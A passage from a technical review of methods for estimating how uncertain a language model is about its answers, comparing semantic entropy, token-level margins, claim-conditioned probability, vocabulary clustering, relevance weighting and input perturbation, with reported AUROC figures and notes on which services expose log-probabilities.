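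The last two columns explain much of this. Grouping answers by meaning raised the mean AUROC by only 0.002 over requiring the same words, and lowered the AUROC in two rows. The answers therefore included few paraphrases that a token-level score would wrongly count as uncertainty. The answer is usually a name, the model usually begins with it, and rival names usually start with different tokens, so most of the uncertainty about the answer is visible at the first token. Gabriel and Wang suggest that the advantage was smaller on TriviaQA (0.016, against 0.036 on PopQA) because its answers are longer and more varied.

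These conditions fail when rival answers begin with the same token, as "John Adams" and "John Tyler" do, or when the model begins with "It was". Like the margin, first-token confidence can't distinguish synonyms from rival answers.

The coarseness of the agreement score may also explain part of the result. With ten samples, agreement can take only eleven values, so many questions tie, and a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a success in the AUROC. First-token confidence almost never ties. Gabriel and Wang didn't test sampling with more answers, or the margin between the top two tokens, so their result supports using a low-compute token score on short questions but doesn't show that the margin is the one to use.

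### When every sample agrees

Suppose a model wrongly dates the sinking of the Titanic to 1913 with a probability of 0.97. All ten of ten sampled answers will be 1913 with a probability of about 0.74, and the semantic entropy will then be zero. The margin will also be wide, so neither signal will indicate the error.

Farquhar and colleagues intend semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would give a different answer. They don't expect it to catch misconceptions learned from the training data, because the model repeats those every time. Semantic entropy still predicted errors well in 2024, so they infer that arbitrary errors were a large share of the total.

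That share may be different in newer models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 8 billion parameters gave confidently wrong answers to short questions, and adds a classifier trained on labelled examples to catch some of what entropy misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. When a model answered wrongly, all its samples fell into a single group from 39% of the time on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% of the time on summaries of invented financial texts.

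These shares probably overstate how often the models repeated the same error, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their vectors rather than by entailment. Two answers went into the same group if their similarity passed 0.90 for the financial summaries, or 0.85 for reading amounts from handwritten cheques. Hoche and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.91 between answers that differed only in the key fact. They used a different encoder, but two amounts that differ in one digit could well end up in the same group.

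The study's results for another score, von Neumann entropy, support this. That score uses the same similarities but doesn't sort the answers into groups, so small differences still count. With GPT-5.4, its AUROC was 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, compared with 0.492 and 0.500 for standard semantic entropy. The samples must have differed in a way that correlated with errors, and grouping them discarded that difference.

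Similarity grouping takes little compute and works in many languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses it for these reasons, with a multilingual encoder and a threshold of 0.75. A looser threshold merges more paraphrases but also more conflicting answers. Recent papers may use "semantic entropy" for either kind of grouping, so poor results with one are not good evidence against the other.

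### Combining samples with token scores

Pawar and colleagues looked for a second signal to use when the samples agree. If the service returns log-probabilities with each complete answer, the program can extract token scores from every sample without generating more text. They tested three ways of doing this.

TopK needs no training. For each question it computes

TopK = average token entropy over all the answers + variance between the answers' average log-probabilities

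The entropy covers only the few candidates that the service returns at each position. The variance is large if the model's word probabilities are much more concentrated in some answers than in others.

The Gated method uses semantic entropy if the samples form two or more groups. If they form only one, it uses a classifier trained on token features, including log-probabilities, margins, entropies and answer length. The Stacked method trains one classifier on both kinds of feature and uses it for every question. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4, with one version of each trained method.

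| Task | Semantic entropy | TopK | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| Ambiguous trivia | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.649 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.409 | 0.516 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Long questions on company filings | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
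| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.802 |
| Mean | 0.550 | 0.695 | 0.608 | 0.679 |

All three outperform semantic entropy on average, and the untrained TopK does best. The question sets are small: the one on company filings has 30 questions, and the others have between 154 and 200 each. On every task, the leading method's confidence interval overlaps with at least one competitor's.

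A weakness of the Gated method is that it returns an entropy for some questions and a probability between 0 and 1 for others, without putting them on the same scale. When nine of ten sampled answers to a question agree, the entropy is about 0.33. A question whose samples all agree ranks as more uncertain than that one whenever the classifier returns 0.34 or more.

TopK's success with GPT-5.4 is not evidence that the margin or token entropy is a useful uncertainty signal. The service returned only one candidate per token for this model, so the entropy term was zero and no margin could be computed. The score was therefore just the variance between answers, which requires sampling. Where more candidates were available, they sometimes helped. On the finance and law questions, going from one candidate to three raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721 and the Stacked average from 0.634 to 0.741.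 These answers often depend on one date or amount, and in one case the model got everything right except the year. On reading comprehension, the extra candidates made no difference to the Stacked method, which already scored 0.767.

Pawar and colleagues also tested CoCoA, an earlier method that multiplies the uncertainty of one answer by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. Across 26 pairings of a model with a task, the Stacked method led or tied for first in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three, and scores based on meaning alone in one. The best version of Stacked came within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26. But Stacked needs answers from the same task that have been labelled right or wrong, and Pawar and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on one task works on another.

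Token scores catch only some of the errors that sampling misses. Among questions where all the samples fell into one group, TopK assigned 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, less uncertainty than the median right answer. For a score with no information, the figure would be 50%. When a model repeats an error and gives every word high probability, detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a document to check the answer against.

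### Which services return log-probabilities

Discrete semantic entropy needs only text, so it works with any model that can answer the same question more than once. The margin needs the log-probabilities of the top two tokens at each position, and by late 2026 the largest providers had restricted access to log-probabilities.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they turn reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two don't return log-probabilities.

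Turning reasoning off didn't always make the margin available in earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but produced a server error when a request asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's probability sets a minimum for the gap only when it is above 0.5, so it doesn't help with near ties.

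Dong's guide announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025, and Google withdrew the feature within about a year. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of Google's cloud service report that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro suddenly stopped returning them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intended. J_Kvt still received log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the Vertex thread had lost them on 2.5 too. A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, points out that Google's newer programming interface lacks the settings for requesting them.

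Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's service use Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the log-probability field in the response as always empty. Sampling still works, but each request returns only one answer, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding and the temperature of 0.5 that worked best for Kuhn and colleagues. OpenAI likewise disallows temperature settings when reasoning is on.

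Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read every logit. Some hosting companies also return part of this information. Together AI returns log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token and suggests using them to send doubtful classifications to a stronger model. It advises against relying on them for open-ended text, where a confident answer can still be wrong, and against comparing them across model families.

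## Grouping tokens by meaning without sampling

Sampling handles paraphrase well, but the model has to write about ten extra answers. The scores from a single answer provide some of the same information, because they cover every possible token at each position. A program can group those tokens by meaning, give less weight to unimportant words, or measure how easily the model's choice changes.

### Sorting the alternatives by entailment

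Fadeeva and colleagues proposed claim-conditioned probability, an early method of this kind, in 2024, and later papers often use it as a baseline. For each word of an answer, the method takes the ten most probable candidates, including the word itself, and puts each one in the word's place. An entailment model then compares the new text with the original.

| Label | How the program treats the candidate |
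|---|---|
| Entails the original | Another way of making the same claim |
| Contradicts the original | A rival value for the same claim |
| Neutral | A different kind of claim, which it ignores |

confidence in a word = Σ p(entailing) ÷ [Σ p(entailing) + Σ p(contradicting)]

Suppose a model completes "The Titanic sank in" with "1912", which has a probability of 0.44, while "April" has 0.40 and "1913" has 0.08. The logit margin is only 0.10. But "April" is neutral, meaning it neither supports nor contradicts "1912", so it is left out and the confidence in "1912" is 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.08), or 0.85. Merging synonyms would not have resolved the near-tie, because "April" and "1912" are not synonyms.

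Tokens are often fragments of words, so the program first builds whole words from them with a short beam search. It sets the confidence to 1 for function words such as "the" and "at". A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' confidences.

The score is closely related to the meaning-level margin, which is the log-ratio of the two highest meaning probabilities. If there is only one rival meaning, the log of confidence ÷ (1 − confidence) equals that margin. If there are several, the method adds their probabilities together. For example, suppose "1912" has probability 0.44, "1913" has 0.42 and "1911" has 0.10. The confidence in "1912" is then 0.46, below one half, because the two rivals have a combined probability of 0.52, even though each is less probable than "1912".

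The neutral label causes trouble when two facts could both be true. Fadeeva and colleagues give "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" as rival fields of study. A person can study two of them, so a strict judge would label the alternatives neutral. The program would then ignore them and report full confidence, no matter how evenly the model had split its probability.

On claims from biographies, the method had an AUROC of 0.66 with Mistral 7B and 0.71 with Jais 13B, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for the best of the other scores. On 100 claims checked by hand, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for a fact-checking tool that could consult Wikipedia. Setting the score of function words to 1 accounted for 0.03 of the AUROC. The same change didn't help plain probability, so the method's advantage doesn't come only from skipping function words. Using five candidates instead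 of ten lowered the AUROC by 0.02, and using more than eight didn't raise it further.

Later work replaced the entailment step with training. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) adds a small network to a model, called an uncertainty head, and trains it on claims labelled true or false. The paper reports that this detects false claims better than untrained methods. *Gaokerena* (2026) applies such a head to Persian medical models and describes its inputs as the model's token probabilities and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The head needs only one answer, but training it requires labelled examples, and it does not explicitly group tokens by meaning.

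### Clustering the vocabulary in advance

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, avoid both the entailment model and the labels. They cluster the model's whole vocabulary once, before anyone asks a question. They join each token's output vector to its input vector, which represents the token when it appears in the model's input, and sort the tokens into 16,000 clusters by cosine similarity. This took 48 seconds to 34 minutes, depending on the model. One cluster from Llama 3 8B contains "TV", "tv", "Television" and "televis", and another contains "trash", "junk" and "garbage".

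Clustering alone can miss fragments, so the program also uses prefix matching. If the model goes on to write "television", the candidates "tele" and "televis" count as matches because the remaining text begins with them. The comparison ignores capitalization and spaces.

At each position, the program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that share a cluster with the written token or match it as a prefix:

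uncertainty = 1 − product of these sums over all positions

If a model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "television" and 0.42 to "TV", grouping the two by meaning gives a combined probability of 0.86. For a one-token answer, the uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability of the answer, falls from 0.56 to 0.14.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct. Compared with the plain probability of the answer, the method raised the average AUROC across the six models by 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions, 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.02 to 0.03 on WebQuestions.

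| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| With prefix matching only | 0.760 | 0.883 | 0.731 |
| With clusters only | 0.791 | 0.884 | 0.738 |
| With both | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |

Prefix matching alone provides about two thirds of the gain on TriviaQA and half of it on WebQuestions. It merges only word fragments and variants in capitalization or spacing, so much of the gain on these two datasets doesn't require any knowledge of meaning. On Natural Questions, nearly all of the gain comes from the clusters. But the clusters also contain spelling variants, so even there the gain can't all be due to synonyms.

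The method beat claim-conditioned probability in 16 of the 18 pairings of a model with a question set, though never by more than 0.02. Its main advantage is speed, as it added 0.5% to 7% to answer generation time, while claim-conditioned probability added 62% to 221%. On average, the added time was 98% lower. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of 3% to 8% for claim-conditioned probability, but on long biographies and different hardware, so the method may save less time elsewhere.

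The clustering method also beat semantic entropy using five extra samples in all 18 pairings. On TriviaQA, even plain probability beat it. This agrees with Gabriel and Wang's finding that token scores work well when answers are short.

These results support adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, but they don't test a margin. The score measures how much probability goes to tokens that agree with the written answer, and doesn't depend on how the rest is divided. If the answer's cluster has 0.45, the score is the same whether one rival has 0.45 or fifty rivals have about 0.01 each. The score also doesn't show whether the written meaning is the most probable one. In the bath example, "puddle" scores 0.40, even though the bath meaning has 0.55.

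The clustering rule can affect the AUROC much more than the number of clusters does. Using 8,000 clusters instead of 16,000 changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. But single linkage, which joins two clusters if any token in one is close enough to any token in the other, cut Llama 3 8B's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.777 to 0.652, well below that of plain probability. This is probably because single linkage builds chains in which each token resembles the next but the tokens at the two ends have little in common.

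### Weighting tokens by relevance

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* that much of the uncertainty in an answer comes from words that hardly affect its meaning. In their example, "density of an object", the word "of" can contribute far more uncertainty than "density". To compute TokenSAR, their score for a single answer, they delete each token in turn and use a small model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original.

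relevance of a token = 1 − similarity of the answer with and without it

TokenSAR = Σ (relevance ÷ total relevance) × (−log p)

Suppose the four words are single tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and relevances of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. The ordinary average of −log p is 0.51, and most of that comes from "of". Weighting by relevance lowers the average to 0.22.

This reduces false alarms from unimportant words, but not from synonyms. In an answer about Baird's invention, "television" is the most relevant word, so TokenSAR gives extra weight to its low probability without accounting for "TV", which has most of the remaining probability. If the answer is a single token, that token has all the weight, so TokenSAR is −log p.

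The evidence for the weighting is weak. In Duan and colleagues' tests of four chat models, TokenSAR had a mean AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the unweighted sum of −log p and 0.644 for the sum divided by length. A version that compares several sampled answers had a larger gain, to 0.727. When Cao and colleagues applied TokenSAR to single answers, it did worse than plain probability in all 18 pairings.

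Better token weights might help. Hoche and colleagues trained a text encoder to detect whether two answers to a question state the same fact. The encoder takes the question and an answer as input, and training moves correct answers to a question closer together and incorrect ones away from them. The encoder gives each token a vector, and they use the vector's length as the token's weight. They report that this improves scores computed from one answer, but the weighting still doesn't compare the written token with its alternatives.

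### Comparing the leading sequences with the rest

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, argue that a confident model may spread its probability over several good answers, so a low top probability needn't mean doubt. They use beam search to find the 100 most probable complete sequences and compute two scores:

ratio = probability of the best sequence ÷ probability of the k-th best

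tail thinness = Σ p², after rescaling the sequences' probabilities to add up to one

The ratio can stay high when two synonyms tie for first place, as can the gap between the first and twentieth tokens that Zhou and colleagues measured. Flores and colleagues chose k using separate examples and found that translation and summarization usually needed a larger k than question answering.

However, the ratio doesn't distinguish rival answers from synonyms. Tail thinness doesn't either, and it also falls as the number of good answers rises. It is 1 if one sequence has all the probability, 0.5 if two share it equally and 0.25 if four do.

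The tests used two small models, BART and Flan-T5, and measured how well each score's ranking of outputs matched a ranking by quality. For Russian–English translation with BART, the rank correlation was 0.78 for tail thinness, compared with 0.60 for the best existing score. On XSUM, a set of news summaries, tail thinness did worse, at 0.13 compared with 0.32. Flores and colleagues report absolute values of the correlations, so their table doesn't show whether a score ranked the outputs in the intended direction. Neither score requires random sampling, but a search that tracks 100 sequences takes far more computation than writing one answer.

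### Disturbing the input

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They make very small changes to the embedding vectors of all the tokens in the prompt and response, then measure how the probability of each response token changes.

In one puzzle, football players swap positions and the model has to work out where Claire ends up. The model writes "left midfielder", but the correct answer is right midfielder. It later begins its conclusion with "At", where "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The disturbance affects these two choices very differently.

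| Choice | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Logit margin before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At" or "After" | 0.252, 0.222 | 0.248, 0.219 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| "left" or "right" | 0.773, 0.222 | 0.696, 0.295 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

The harmless word looks uncertain by its logit margin and the wrong word looks fairly safe, but the change in probability identifies the wrong word. Wen and colleagues suggest that a token sensitive to small changes depends heavily on earlier steps, whereas an opening such as "At" depends on them very little.

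The score has two versions. The random version adds random noise 20 times and takes the variance of the generated token's log-probability. The adversarial version finds the direction of change that most reduces the probability of the whole response, takes one small step in that direction and records how far each token's log-probability falls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the random version added 0.90 seconds to an average generation time of 12.8 seconds, and the adversarial version added 0.28 seconds.

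To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected responses that contained an error and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong sentence in each. People agreed with its choice in 94% of the 180 cases they checked. For each score, the table gives the share of responses whose first wrong sentence was among the 10% of sentences ranked most uncertain.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, logic | GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA |
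|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Highest token entropy | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| TokenSAR | 20% | 29% | 18% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Random disturbance | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Adversarial disturbance | 45% | 42% | 32% |

Choosing sentences at random would find about 10%. The advantage is clear in the two Llama tests, which used 300 responses each, but less certain for GPT-OSS-20B, which was tested on only 100.

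On false claims in biographies, the disturbance methods had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, while a method based on repeated sampling reached 0.78 to 0.89. A model that has learned a wrong birthplace may keep giving it when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity to such changes therefore seems better at detecting reasoning errors than gaps in knowledge. Wen and colleagues also didn't test sensitivity specifically on synonyms, so it is unclear whether a choice between "television" and "TV" would look as stable as the one between "At" and "After".

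### Computing a meaning-level margin

None of these methods computes a margin between meanings, but a program could do so for a short answer from the 20 most probable tokens at the position where the answer begins:

1. Convert the log-probabilities to probabilities.
2. Merge tokens that differ only in capitals or spaces, unless this changes the word.
3. Ask a judge that has read the question which of the remaining tokens give the same answer, and add up the probabilities in each class.
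4. Put fragments, opening words and everything outside the list in an undecided group.
5. Take the log of the leading class's probability divided by the runner-up's, and work out how far the undecided group could change the result.

Suppose the text so far is "John Logie Baird is famous for inventing the", and the model returns these invented probabilities.

| Candidate | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
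| television | 0.31 | Television |
| TV | 0.24 | Television |
| Television | 0.06 | Television |
| radio | 0.09 | Radio |
| telephone | 0.08 | Telephone |
| first | 0.05 | Undecided |
| tele | 0.05 | Undecided |
| mechanical | 0.03 | Undecided |
| Twelve other tokens | 0.05 | Undecided |
| Tokens outside the list | 0.04 | Undecided |

The logit margin between "television" and "TV" is log(0.31 ÷ 0.24), or 0.26. The television class has probability 0.61 and the runner-up, radio, has 0.09, so the meaning-level margin is log(0.61 ÷ 0.09), or 1.91. The undecided group has 0.22. If all of it belonged to radio, television would still lead by log(0.61 ÷ 0.31), or 0.68. If all of it belonged to television, the margin would be log(0.83 ÷ 0.09), or 2.22.

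If the application needs a narrower range, the program can have the model continue from each undecided candidate in the list. Suppose "first" and "mechanical" lead to "television", but "tele", which prefix matching would have counted as support for television, leads to "telephone". Television now has 0.69, telephone is the new runner-up with 0.13, and 0.09 remains undecided. The margin is log(0.69 ÷ 0.13), or 1.67, with a range from 1.14 to 1.79. This is an approximation because it treats each continuation as certain, when "tele" could lead to either word.

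If the program always compares the written answer's class with the most probable other class, the margin can be negative. A negative margin, such as −0.32 when the model writes "puddle", means that greedy decoding chose a less probable meaning, so the sign is worth keeping.

Hoche and colleagues' encoder is a candidate for the judge because it takes the question into account. On sampled answers, it raised the mean AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Its training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. If a prompt asked for one faction in the English Civil War, that training would favour merging "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians". The two words differ in meaning, but both are correct answers, so merging them would remove a false alarm.

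If a model's probabilities are unavailable, a program could use the logits of a stand-in model, as in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. Those logits may give a useful general warning of uncertainty, but they are a poor basis for this calculation because the stand-in might divide its probability between "television" and "TV" quite differently from the original model.

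The procedure is untested. A simple experiment would be to compute the meaning-level margin, the summed probability and the ordinary logit margin for the same answers, using the same clusters. Comparing the two margins would show what grouping adds, and comparing the meaning-level margin with the summed probability would show whether the runner-up adds any information.

### Hard cases

TokenSAR, the ratio, tail thinness and the disturbance methods don't compare the candidates' meanings, so they never merge two words by mistake, but they also can't distinguish a harmless tie between synonyms from other ties. The other methods depend on grouping candidates correctly, which is difficult in three kinds of case.

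**Words with several senses.** Cao and colleagues group "plane" with "airplane" and "aircraft". This does no harm in a geometry question, because a model that means a flat surface will give "aircraft" almost no probability. But if the question is what kind of vehicle a helicopter is, "aircraft" is right and "plane" is wrong. If the two words had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, their combined probability would be 0.95, and the answer would look nearly certain even if the model wrote "plane".

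Claim-conditioned probability uses the preceding words of the claim, which helps it tell separate senses apart, but it may fail here too. If the model writes "plane", the alternative "aircraft" doesn't entail it and may count as neutral, in which case the method ignores "aircraft", the correct answer. A judge for the meaning-level margin would need to treat the two words as competing answers to this question, though they are interchangeable in many others.

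Cao and colleagues leave numerals out of their clusters because different numbers can have similar vectors. This keeps "1912" and "1913" apart, but it also stops the clusters from joining "20" and "twenty". Claim-conditioned probability handles dates well because an entailment model should label two different years for the same event as contradictory. The clusters don't exclude names, so if two cities or surnames had similar enough vectors, the program would add up their probabilities. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

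*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) finds that token vectors contain a wide range of information about meaning, which supports clustering them. But *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), which used only 40 clusters, notes that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often share a cluster because both concern temperature. This should happen less often with 16,000 clusters, and the members that Cao and colleagues list for the "cold" cluster include "chilly" and "chilled" but not "hot".

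Two answers can start with tokens that differ in meaning and still say the same thing, as in "Paris is the capital" and "France's capital is Paris". Good clusters separate "Paris" from "France", so the summed probability falls even though the answers agree. Cao and colleagues' prompts asked for brief answers, so their results provide little evidence about this case. Claim-conditioned probability often classes the other opening as neutral and excludes it, which is correct here.

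Ignoring openings also has a drawback, because some openings affect the answer. The program would correctly give full confidence to "At" in the puzzle about football positions, but it would do the same for "We" in "We can calculate", the opening that led PaLM-2 to the right price for the glasses.

When a token only begins an answer, the model must continue it far enough to reveal that answer before a meaning-level margin can group it with others. This takes a word or two for "first" or "mechanical". If 20 candidate tokens each begin a long piece of reasoning, the model has to write 20 full responses, which takes more computation than the ten samples semantic entropy usually needs.
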